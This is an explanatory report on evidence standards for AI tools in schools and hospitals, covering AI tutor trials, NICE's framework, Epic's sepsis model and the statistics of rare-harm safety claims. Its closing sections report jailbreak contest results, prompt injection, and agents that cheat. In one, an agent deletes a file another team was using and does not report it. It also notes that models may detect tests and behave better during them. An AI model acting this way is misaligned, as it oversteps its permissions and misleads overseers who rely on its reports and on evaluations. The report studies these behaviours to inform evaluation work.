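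A district that copied the trial would need support staff as well as the software. Each school in the trial had a field monitor who charged the devices, prepared them before lessons and fixed technical problems.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

The Tennessee students already had daily remedial math sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in most schools were some mix of teaching and other math software.

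The gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, at a cost of roughly $15 per student per year. Khanmigo may have contributed little to it. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations, which is between the two estimates from an earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor, 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently.

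The records of students' messages are consistent with this. Nearly all the students (96 percent) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced, and in 17 percent of the exercises where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts and messages such as "idk". Students have made little use of other AI tutors too. In a Stanford study described by LA School Report, students were supposed to use a program for an hour a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

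In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder wanted to "anchor on" a larger figure, 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of participation. That effect is worth knowing because many students left the remedial sessions during the trial and stopped using the program. But the 0.14 figure comes from the second year, which went better than the first. The same estimate for both years together was 0.09.

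### A study assistant in Maryland

The fall of 0.37 standard deviations in the Maryland result would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argued that this result is hard to believe because only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40 percent of those opened it only once.

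Across all courses, the estimated fall was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5 percent level. If the assistant had harmed only the students who opened it, their grades would have had to fall by 0.29/0.15, or almost two standard deviations, enough to take a median student to about the 3rd percentile. The assistant could have done harm indirectly, for example if instructors who offered it made students feel freer to use other chatbots. But with only 15 instructors in each group, differences in teaching or grading could also account for much of the gap.

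Even if the harm was real, the trial provides little evidence about tutoring, because the assistant answered questions directly unless the instructor switched it to a mode that guided students toward the answer. Only two instructors had it in that mode at the end of the semester. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their findings concern the assistant as the university had set it up.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost asked Liu to test the assistant before the university offered it to all 40,000 students. The university deserves credit for this. Few buyers run such trials, though any institution that introduces a product in stages could choose by lottery who gets it first.

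### The tiers these trials would support

Under the statute's wording, the Sierra Leone trial could put Guided Learning in Tier 1 for an American school, because the statute does not restrict where a study takes place. But the regulation for competitive grants requires the students and settings in the study to overlap with the buyer's, and a suburban district in Ohio would struggle to show that.

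The Tennessee trial also fits the statute's Tier 1, since its main preregistered estimate was positive and significant, although a reviewer applying the regulation might count its 18 schools as a single site because they are in one district. The trial would suit an American district much better. But the Tier 1 rating would apply to Khan Academy and Khanmigo together, so the vendor could truthfully advertise "AI tutor, ESSA Tier 1" when most or all of the gain came from ordinary practice exercises.

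The Maryland trial does not qualify the assistant for any evidence tier. Under the statute, it also would not disqualify the assistant from a tier if someone else had published a positive study.

These trials do not show that AI tutors work. Google and Fab AI compared ordinary lessons with a package of new lesson plans, devices, work in pairs and Gemini, and they describe the teachers' part as just as essential as the AI's. Oreopoulos and Low compared two mixtures of software and teaching. To find out what the AI adds, researchers have to give both groups the same software and switch the AI on for only one.

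Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, made this comparison with more than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district. They also varied whether students had to master one kind of problem before moving on. On a test a week later, students who had both the AI and the mastery rule showed the most encouraging results, but their gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material they had practiced. This is the most relevant comparison for a district that already owns practice software and is deciding whether to pay extra for the AI version.

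A large trial with a better result is even less useful to vendors. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their classes. Learning improved, and students took part in their courses as much as before. But the instructors built a wide variety of tools, so the result supports letting instructors design them and doesn't qualify any particular product for an evidence tier.

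### How much causal research there is

Stanford's AI Hub for Education has tried to count the good studies in a review of the whole field. For Stanford's AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, researchers went through more than 800 papers. As Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) summarizes the result, only 20 had strong causal evidence, and none of the 20 took place in American schools. (Accelerate is a nonprofit that commissions evaluations of educational programs.)

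The figure of zero for American schools is out of date, because both Tennessee experiments appeared in August 2026. But two experiments on middle-school math in one county are little evidence for a country with thousands of school districts.

*Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), by Bellwether, a nonprofit that advises on education policy, cites a database of more than 300 AI tools for education. Even if each of the 20 studies had tested a different tool in that database, more than nine tenths of the tools would have no study of their own.

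### What changes after a trial

A trial of an AI tutor tests a particular combination of the model, the developer's instructions to it (the prompt), and the interface that students see. A vendor can change all three before anyone publishes the results.

The product changed during two of the three trials. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks in Sierra Leone. In January 2026, during the second year in Tennessee, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default. After the trial, it redesigned the software so that Khanmigo would start helping during practice without waiting for students to ask. The main problem in Tennessee was that students didn't ask for help, so the trial may underestimate the current product's effect.

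Google and Fab AI deliberately let the update go ahead because a real classroom would also get the latest version. That is sensible if a school wants to know how a Gemini subscription will affect its students. But nobody can tell from the result whether the older model, the newer one or both produced the gain.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on exams taken without it. A version that only guided students avoided this harm. A vendor could turn one version into the other by rewriting a few paragraphs of the prompt, and the school might never find out.

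### A timeline for the reading tutor

Suppose the company with the fictional AI reading tutor begins its 800-student trial in August 2026 and adopts a new model every February and August. The researchers publish five months after the last test, which is about how long Google and Fab AI took. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, Google and Fab AI finished collecting data on December 10, 2025 and dated their report May 15, 2026. A clearinghouse then takes a year to rate the fictional company's study, which is quick for a thorough review.

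| Date | Event | Model in the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Lottery and first lessons | 1st |
| February 2027 | Trial half finished | 2nd |
| May 2027 | Final reading test | 2nd |
| October 2027 | Researchers publish an effect of 0.10 | 3rd |
| October 2028 | Clearinghouse publishes a Tier 1 rating | 5th |
| August 2029 | A district that bought on the rating starts lessons | 7th |

The district's children will use the tutor's seventh model, although the trial covered only the first two. If the district had skipped the clearinghouse and bought the tutor for August 2028, its children would have started with the fifth model.

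How much this matters depends on how much each update changes what children learn. Suppose the average AI tutor has no effect, and each new model preserves 90 percent of a tutor's advantage over that average. After the five updates since the final test, the best guess for an effect that was 0.10 would be $0.10 \times 0.9^5$, or about 0.06. If each update preserved 99 percent, it would be about 0.095. Both percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that newer models teach better. In either case, an official could reasonably treat the old trial as encouraging, but should not expect exactly the gain advertised in the brochure.

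### Lower tiers for fast-changing tools

Bellwether's *Signals of Quality in AI-Powered Ed Tech Tools* (2026) points out that traditional research on effectiveness can take years and is especially hard for small vendors. Bellwether's *State Education Agency Resource Guide* (2026) therefore recommends the two lowest tiers for AI tools that change quickly, saying these tiers "allow greater flexibility without compromising on evidence".

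Tiers 3 and 4 require weaker evidence. Tier 4 requires no measured benefit, and a product can look effective in a Tier 3 study only because the students who used it were keen. The findings of these correlational studies also do not stay valid longer than those of a randomized trial, because both kinds of study test only the version students used.

A better argument for Tier 3 is that a vendor can repeat a correlational study every year from its usage records at little cost. If the same kinds of students choose to use the tutor each year, the selection bias should stay about the same, so a sudden drop in the estimate would be a warning that an update had made the tutor worse. The argument for Tier 4 is that a rationale about teaching can outlast any one model. In 2029, children who misread a word will still need to hear the right pronunciation, though the tutor may not still give it to them.

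Bellwether also recommends that states keep evaluating products after buying them and require vendors to disclose their regression tests, in which a developer repeats a fixed set of checks after changing the model or prompt. The company with the reading tutor could keep 500 recordings of children whose mistakes a teacher has marked, and check that each new version catches as many of them as the last. Such a test takes hours instead of years. It would show whether the tutor still detects mistakes, but not whether it helps children read better.

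### Faster trials

Researchers are also trying to make trials quick enough to keep up with new AI tools. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes rapid randomized trials, led by practitioners, of Medly, an AI tutor that gives pupils feedback on written answers for GCSE science. Pupils in England take GCSE exams at about 16.

*StudentBench* (2026) goes further by adding new AI models to its trial as they become available. The trial randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The tests, procedures and means of recruiting students are already in place, so the researchers can test a new model without starting again. But adults preparing for the GRE are very different from second-graders learning to read, and the AI tutors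 are general models with simple prompts, not products that a school could buy.

Rapid trials are better suited to testing whether a tutor works than whether its latest version is an improvement. A simple trial needs about 800 students in each group for an effect of 0.10 standard deviations to be statistically significant, but about 20,000 for a 0.02 improvement over the previous version.

Quicker trials also make it easier for vendors to exploit the rule that one positive study is enough, because they can run more trials and advertise only the best.

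### Publishing every result

To counter selective reporting, Accelerate publishes a summary of every evaluation it commissioned for the 2025–26 school year, whether encouraging, disappointing or inconclusive. Independent researchers carried out the studies, which followed roughly 21,000 students in 14 states. The vendors and districts agreed to take part before they knew the results, so a vendor cannot bury a bad result by calling the study a "pilot".

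Accelerate designed the studies to meet Tier 2, so selection bias can still affect them. Barshay describes an Arizona study of Goblins, a math website with an AI tutor. Half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, far more than the roughly 5 percent who typically use educational software as recommended. These students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all, but Barshay warns that the study cannot prove Goblins caused the difference.

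Goblins is less cautious on its website, where it cites an "ESSA Tier 2 study" and compares the effect of two problems a week to that of a better teacher. Vendors can still overstate their own results even when every study is published. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized trial of Goblins, which would establish whether the version offered at the time works.

Another positive study, Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026), reports that young children in Arkansas whose teachers used LitLab, which listens to them read aloud like the fictional tutor, scored higher on the state literacy test than similar children. Accelerate said that such a large effect over a fairly short period needed further study.

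The real test of the promise will be whether disappointing results are published. Accelerate's September announcement gave the number of students and states but not the number of evaluations, so outsiders can't use it to check whether any are missing. A public list of all the studies, with the date each result is due, would let them check.

### Testing again after major changes

Schools could also require a vendor to repeat its trial after any major change. Someone has to decide which changes are major, and a vendor that decides for itself has a reason to call them all minor. For the reading tutor, it would be sensible to count a new model, a new rule about when to give the answer, or a new way of starting the conversation as major, but not a new color scheme.

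The vendor could sometimes test a major update in schools that already use the tutor. It would give the update to a randomly chosen half of them first, then compare their scores with the others' at the end of the term. The test would miss a small decline, but with enough schools it could detect an update that lowered scores by 0.10 standard deviations, which would erase the tutor's entire benefit. Vendors would have to keep the old version running for a term. A small company that builds on another firm's model can do that only while that firm still offers the model the old version uses.

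Which changes will matter is also hard to predict. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo when it was open by default, although this had seemed an obvious way to reach students who never clicked on it. Khan Academy could learn this from its existing message records, without another two-year trial.

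## Evidence standards and vendor claims in hospitals

A vocabulary game and a program that screens children for dyslexia can earn the same ESSA tier with the same kind of study, although a mistake by the screening program could do a child much more harm. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth paying for, expects vendors to have more evidence for products that perform riskier functions.

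### How the framework works

NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) covers most apps and standalone software that the NHS might buy. It contains 21 standards, and a product's tier determines which apply.

| Tier | What the product does | Example | Standards that can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, with no measurable effect on individual patients' health | Software that manages non-clinical staffing | 17 |
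| B | Helps people communicate about care, keep a health diary or live healthily | A mood diary | 20 |
| C | Informs or guides treatment, diagnoses a condition or treats it | Software that reads the scans of stroke patients | 21 |

Every vendor should show that its product meets the relevant safety and data rules, has worked in a British pilot and is affordable. Tier B adds standards on reliable health information, credibility with British professionals and the protection of vulnerable users. Tier C adds one more standard, evidence that the product is effective, which is usually the most expensive to meet.

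The evidence of effectiveness a vendor needs also depends on what the product does. If software records blood pressure for a doctor to review later, an evaluation in ordinary use may be enough. If it looks for early signs of disease, the vendor needs at least one high-quality study in a setting relevant to Britain, which can be a study of the software's accuracy. Software that treats a condition needs a study comparing it with the care patients already get, preferably a randomized trial but otherwise a quasi-experiment. NICE tolerates less uncertainty where a mistake could kill or disable someone.

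NICE's Tier C therefore means that a hospital should ask for a lot of evidence, whether or not the vendor has any, while ESSA's Tier 1 means that the vendor has a good study, whether or not the product is dangerous. Until 2021 NICE numbered its tiers, and Tier 3 was the most demanding, the reverse of the American order. A dyslexia screener with only a rationale counts as "evidence-based" for most purposes under ESSA, but software that diagnoses a condition and has only a rationale would fall short under NICE's approach.

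NICE makes an exception for new products. A vendor that meets 16 of the standards can enter a program that pilots early technology, without proof of effectiveness or results from a pilot, but it must agree with the evaluator on what data to collect. This is much like ESSA's Rationale tier (Tier 4), except that the product enters a supervised study, while a Tier 4 vendor can sell to any willing district.

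The framework grades evidence of benefit more than evidence of safety. NICE's original instructions left safety to the medical device regulator, and the NHS has separate criteria for clinical safety, data protection and security. According to HTN's *Digital technology assessment criteria refreshed to create simpler more trusted pathway* (2026), the NHS recently cut the number of questions in those criteria by a quarter, partly to remove duplication.

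### What the 2022 revision added for AI

The first version of NICE's framework excluded AI that keeps learning after a hospital buys it. In August 2022, NICE extended the framework to cover these products and added several expectations for AI in general. Vendors should describe the data they used to train and test the model, how they decided which answers were correct, and how closely the patients in the data resemble those who will use the product.

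NICE also suggests that hospitals test AI in "silent mode", where the software runs on data from the hospital's own patients but clinicians do not see its output. Staff later compare the output with what happened to the patients. This lets the hospital check whether the software performs as promised before its output can harm anyone.

The vendor and the buyer should agree on a plan for measuring performance after the sale. The plan may cover how often the vendor will update the model, how it will detect worse results in particular groups of patients, and whom it will tell. If an update changes the product's purpose, the buyer should evaluate the product again. But these details are only suggestions, so a hospital with little bargaining power may end up with a weak plan. A similar agreement would help a school whose AI tutor gets a new model twice a year.

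Bahadori, Buckle and colleagues (2025) argued in *Evolving Digital Health Technologies* that the framework is too static for AI and makes too little use of evidence from everyday care. This seems only partly fair, because the pilots and monitoring plans supply that kind of evidence. They also argued that small firms struggle to pay for the required studies, which is more persuasive, though they collected no new data on how many firms have given up.

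### Whether anyone uses it

NHS buyers do not have to use NICE's framework. NICE expected to review it every year, but in May 2026 NICE's website still listed the August 2022 version as the latest. The next update was supposed to follow the medical device regulator's reforms for software and AI. The government and NICE plan a similar framework for technology in social care, according to VODG's *Developing Evidence for Digital Technologies in Adult Social Care* (2026).

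NHS England commissioned the framework and wanted it to suit buyers who were not experts in medicine, software or the assessment of health technology. *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) reported that the framework was downloaded more than 19,000 times in two years. Of the 46 people who completed a survey about the draft, 80 percent said they knew how to use it. But downloads do not show who read the document or whether it changed a purchase, and respondents to a later survey said that NICE needed to engage more with the officials who buy services. There seems to be no published study of how often those officials use the framework.

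Two researchers who knew the field well did not apply the original tiers consistently. In *Medical Mobile App Classification Using the National Institute for Health and Care* (Nwe, Larsen and colleagues, 2020), a clinician and an academic independently classified all 76 apps in the NHS's online library from their descriptions. They agreed on 42, or 55 percent. Chance alone would have produced about 35 percent agreement, so they achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance (a kappa of 0.32).

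Some of the disagreements were oversights, but 28 remained after the two had discussed them. A mindfulness exercise, for example, could count as managing one's own anxiety or as treatment for an anxiety disorder, which required stronger evidence. Nwe and colleagues warned that vendors could use this ambiguity to get into a lower tier. Conversely, a simple body mass index calculator could land in the top tier and need a high-quality study of its effects. NICE has since redrawn the categories, but nobody appears to have repeated the test.

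Many products would also have failed the standards. Forsyth, Chase and colleagues (2021), in *Application of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Evidence Standards*, examined published studies of 39 technologies that help people manage type 2 diabetes. Thirteen met the "best practice" standard, three met only the minimum and 23 met neither. Common reasons for failing were the lack of a comparison group or of any measurable improvement. The researchers judged each technology by its strongest study, which was fairly generous. However, all the studies predated the standards and half the technologies were automated text messages, so the result is weak evidence about AI vendors today.

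A vendor that meets the standards has not been assessed by NICE, and buyers may not realize this. In *Healthcare professional and commissioners’ perspectives*, an interview study about digital tools for long-term conditions, one buyer said that backing from NICE would make them more confident in an app. Buyers could easily mistake "Meets NICE evidence standards" on a brochure for that backing.

### Epic's sepsis model

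Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records. The model calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their record and could alert staff.

In its documents for customers, Epic reported an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. This measure is the chance that the model will give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic developed the model using records of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, but outsiders had little published evidence to examine.

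In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested the sepsis model on patients at their own hospital, the University of Michigan's. They analyzed 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They left out patients whose clinicians were receiving the alerts, so the study was close to a test in silent mode. The model's accuracy, measured as the area under the ROC curve, was 0.63.

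At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, so staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis as recorded in hospital billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as a customer should before using it. That is reasonable advice for using the model, but it also means that a hospital could not rely on the advertised accuracy without first tuning the model itself.

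In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, changing the definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found that the original version's accuracy was 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill had come from signs that doctors already suspected an infection.

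The model may still have helped some patients. In a randomized trial of 598 patients in an Ohio emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts. If hospitals used ESSA's statute, that trial alone could put the model in Tier 1, and the Michigan study would not remove it. Both results may be correct, because an inaccurate alert can be useful if a pharmacist follows it up quickly, even if the same alert would disrupt a busy ward.

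NICE's standard on effectiveness might not have exposed the problem, since Epic could have offered its own study of accuracy. A silent test would have exposed it, even one smaller than Michigan's. With 50 sepsis cases, which Michigan would see in about 750 stays, a measured accuracy of 0.63 would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.72, entirely below Epic's range. A small hospital with 1,500 admissions a year and a similar rate of sepsis could collect that much data in six months.

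### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that used generative AI to summarize patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is a statement the AI made up, such as a diagnosis the patient never had.

The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals had been using Pieces' software. The state alleged that the company's error-rate figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its error rate accurately. It paid no fine, but agreed that for five years it would either explain how it defined and calculated any such figure it advertised or have an independent auditor check the figure. It also had to tell customers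 about known ways the product could cause harm.

The settlement did not establish the true error rate, and the state published no measurement of its own, so outsiders can't tell how far off Pieces's figure was. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the Epic case that a vendor's number was false, but it is good evidence that hospitals bought software with a safety claim they could not have checked.

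If the true rate is one severe error per 100,000 summaries, reviewers who read 300,000 summaries would expect to find three and would have about a 5 percent chance of finding none. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is no higher than advertised, they would therefore have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, this would take one person more than 12 years.

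A hospital could catch a gross exaggeration with a smaller test. If one summary in 200 contained a severe error, staff who checked 600 summaries against the full records would expect to find three. But if the true rate were one in 10,000, ten times the advertised rate, they would most likely find none.

The most useful requirement before purchase would have been for Pieces to explain how it arrived at its claimed rate of one severe error in 100,000. NICE expects vendors of AI to say how they established the correct answers in their test data. A buyer could have asked what Pieces counted as "severe", who looked for the errors, and how many summaries they had read. A vendor that had read only 5,000 summaries could not have supported that rate.

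The choice of tier would also have mattered. A vendor could describe a summary tool as a way to save staff time, which suggests Tier A, where no evidence of effectiveness is needed. NICE excludes software that influences treatment from that tier, and a summary that omits an allergy could certainly influence treatment. But someone has to notice that the tool doesn't belong in Tier A, and the experts in Nwe's study often disagreed about less subtle cases.

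### How many hospitals check

The best data on whether hospitals check models on their own data come from American surveys. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023. About 65 percent used predictive models, most of which came from the supplier of their electronic records. Of the hospitals that used models, 61 percent had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias.

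The US health department's technology office reported higher figures for 2024 in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). That year, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI, and 82 percent of those said they evaluated it for accuracy. Some of the rise may be real, but the two analyses may have counted evaluations differently. Both also rely on self-reports, and a hospital could count anything from a six-month silent test to a few hours of spreadsheet checks as an evaluation.

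No survey seems to have established how many hospitals can afford a proper test. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins and hospitals in larger systems were more likely to evaluate their models, which suggests that money and expertise matter. A silent test of a sepsis model needs few patients, but the hospital has to pay someone to extract the scores and decide which patients had sepsis, work that Michigan had a research team to do.

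There is less evidence from Britain. Digital Watch's *UK strengthens AI healthcare governance to ensure safety, equity and system-wide evaluation* reports that local NHS assessments of AI may lack consistency and reliability, but gives no count of these assessments. HTN reported that 61 percent of respondents in research for a national commission on AI in healthcare thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient.

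### What schools and governments could borrow

Setting evidence requirements by a product's function would also work well outside hospitals. A school district could ask for little evidence about software that plans bus routes, more about an AI tutor, and the most about a program that helps decide which children get special education. A city could ask for less evidence about a chatbot that gives office hours than about one that tells people whether they qualify for a benefit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Care and consideration* (2026) found limited regulation or guidance for many uses of AI in the public sector, and this scheme would fill that gap. But vendors would have the same reason as in health care to describe their products as harmless office tools, so the buyer should choose the tier.

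Silent tests would suit some of these products. A district could run a dyslexia screener on children whom a specialist is about to assess, withhold its results from the specialist, and later compare them with the specialist's findings. A benefits office could run software alongside its caseworkers before letting it influence decisions. That test would be harder to interpret, because caseworkers make mistakes and software that agreed with them would repeat those mistakes.

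An AI tutor can't run in silent mode, because it has no effect until a child uses it. Michigan could check Epic's sepsis model against its own records of which patients developed sepsis, but a school district needs a comparison group to judge a tutor.

Hospitals also have clinicians who can overrule bad advice. They are more likely to catch a false alarm than a missed case or a false summary, since a nurse who has to read the whole record to check a summary has saved no time. Teachers can notice when an AI tutor corrects a child wrongly, but a teacher with 25 children wearing headsets will hear very little of what the tutor says.

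The other big difference is that hospitals have regulators for medical AI, while no agency with similar powers approves AI tutors. Regulators still protect hospitals less than a school official might assume. Epic's sepsis model, for example, spread without authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration. Britain is trying to strengthen its system. On October 6, 2026, the government accepted all 44 of the national commission's recommendations, and it plans to monitor medical AI throughout its use instead of relying on a single approval, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. The commission also recommended stronger enforcement powers for the regulator, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*.

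Texas used its general law against deceptive trade practices to pursue Pieces, so it did not need a medical regulator. States could use similar laws against companies that advertise false error rates to schools or cities.

England is also taking over some of the work from local buyers. NICE is extending its national evaluations to more devices and digital tools, and Clinical Services Journal's *Faster, fairer access to HealthTech under new national programme* reports that the NHS will start to reimburse those that prove clinically effective and worth their cost. An American state could do the same for the riskiest school software. One team with statistical training would evaluate a dyslexia screener once, so that each district would not have to assess the vendor's claims itself.

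## Ranking evidence about safety

A national team evaluating school software would have to judge whether each product was safe as well as whether it worked. Suppose the maker of the fictional AI reading tutor claims that fewer than one child in 10,000 will get a dangerous answer from it in a school year. The ESSA tiers don't cover such claims, and a trial with several hundred children will usually miss a harm this rare.

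### How many clean tests are enough

If each child has a chance $p$ of getting a dangerous answer, the chance that none of $n$ children gets one is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of one in 10,000 and a trial of 400 children using the tutor, that is $0.9999^{400}$, or about 96 percent. So the trial has only about a 4 percent chance of including even one case, and otherwise the vendor could truthfully report that no child in the trial came to harm.

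A clean trial does put a limit on the rate. By convention, the limit is the rate at which so clean a record would turn up only 5 percent of the time, which means solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates the answer is close to

$$p = \frac{3}{n}$$

With 400 children and no cases, the vendor can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about one in 133. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the vendor needs about 30,000 clean tests. By the same rule, a hospital would have had to check 300,000 summaries to confirm Pieces's advertised error rate.

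One dangerous answer in 30,000 tests raises the limit to about one in 6,300. The vendor would then need about 47,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to bring the limit back to one in 10,000.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble what children will actually say. A vendor could write 300 questions, reword each one 100 times and advertise 30,000 tests. But if the tutor handles every version of a question the same way, those tests provide only about as much evidence as 300, which supports a failure-rate limit of only one in 100.

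When a harm also happens without the software, researchers need a comparison group. Suppose one child in 1,000 would have a serious crisis during a term without an AI tutor, and two in 1,000 would with one. A trial would need about 23,500 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. It would need about 1,600 per group to have the same chance of detecting a reading gain of 0.10 standard deviations.

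### ESSA's rules applied to safety

If researchers replaced "raises scores" with "does no harm", ESSA's rules would favor the weakest studies. A tutor that doesn't work has about a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant gain in a randomized trial, whatever the trial's size. But if "no sign of harm" counted as success, a tutor that endangered one child in 10,000 would pass a 400-child trial 96 percent of the time and a 40-child trial almost always.

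A rule that one positive study is enough would be even worse, because a vendor with one clean test would keep its rating even if five later tests found dangerous answers. For safety, a single bad result can matter more than many good ones. If the company says the tutor never leaks recordings, one confirmed leak disproves the claim.

The tiers also don't account for how severe a harm is or how many people it affects. If two million children use the tutor, a harm that affects one in 10,000 each year will affect 200 of them. An official might accept that if the tutor teaches those children a wrong spelling, but not if it gives them dangerous advice when they are in distress.

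### Attacking the product on purpose

Testers can save effort by looking where failures are likely. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, they try to make a system misbehave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes contests in which anyone can try to break anonymous AI models for prizes. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8 percent of which succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

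A persistent attacker will do better than those figures suggest. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 26 percent chance of breaking the hardest model at least once, and 1,000 attempts would give a 95 percent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and skill matters a lot. Only 1,179 of the contestants broke anything, but they averaged about 133 breaks each.

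A break rate depends on the attackers as well as the model. In an earlier contest run with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4 percent. The drop to 2.8 percent by November 2026 doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, the attackers and the behaviors they tried to provoke had all changed.

Red teaming can show a school that a determined 14-year-old could get the AI tutor to explain how to make a weapon. But because red teamers aren't trying to behave like ordinary second-graders, their results don't show how often those children will get a wrong or frightening answer.

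### Models that cheat, and models that notice tests

AI systems can also misbehave when nobody provokes them. Gray Swan tests how often AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary assignments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

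| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance. A city that wants an agent to process permit applications has good reason to ask which model the agent uses. The developer's name isn't enough, since Google's two models differ by more than 50 percentage points.

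Small differences between models are much weaker evidence than large ones. The test has only 25 scenarios, and testers repeat each variant five times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could easily be luck. By the rule of three, even a model that never cheated in 125 runs could have a true rate of 2.4 percent. The rate could be higher still, because the rule assumes independent runs and repeated runs of one scenario are hardly independent. The test can identify a model that cheats half the time, but it can't confirm that a model cheats less than once in 10,000 tasks.

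The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Anyone assigning a single "safety tier" would have to decide how much resistance to hidden instructions makes up for a tendency to cheat, and a school and a bank might reasonably decide differently.

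Safety tests also depend on detecting the failures that occur. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search records of its own tests for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its counts reflect what its tool detected, not how a model behaves in absolute terms. If a monitor catches only half of the failures, 30,000 tests with no detected failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 5,000, not one in 10,000.

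A harder problem is that some models can detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, 0.8 percent. That could mean that it cheats less in general, or that it cheats less when it suspects a test.

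Suppose a model recognizes nine in ten tests as tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes all 30,000 tests, only 3,000 of them give evidence about its ordinary behavior, and the estimated upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Nobody knows what share of tests any actual product recognizes. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model can still notice that a situation looks artificial.

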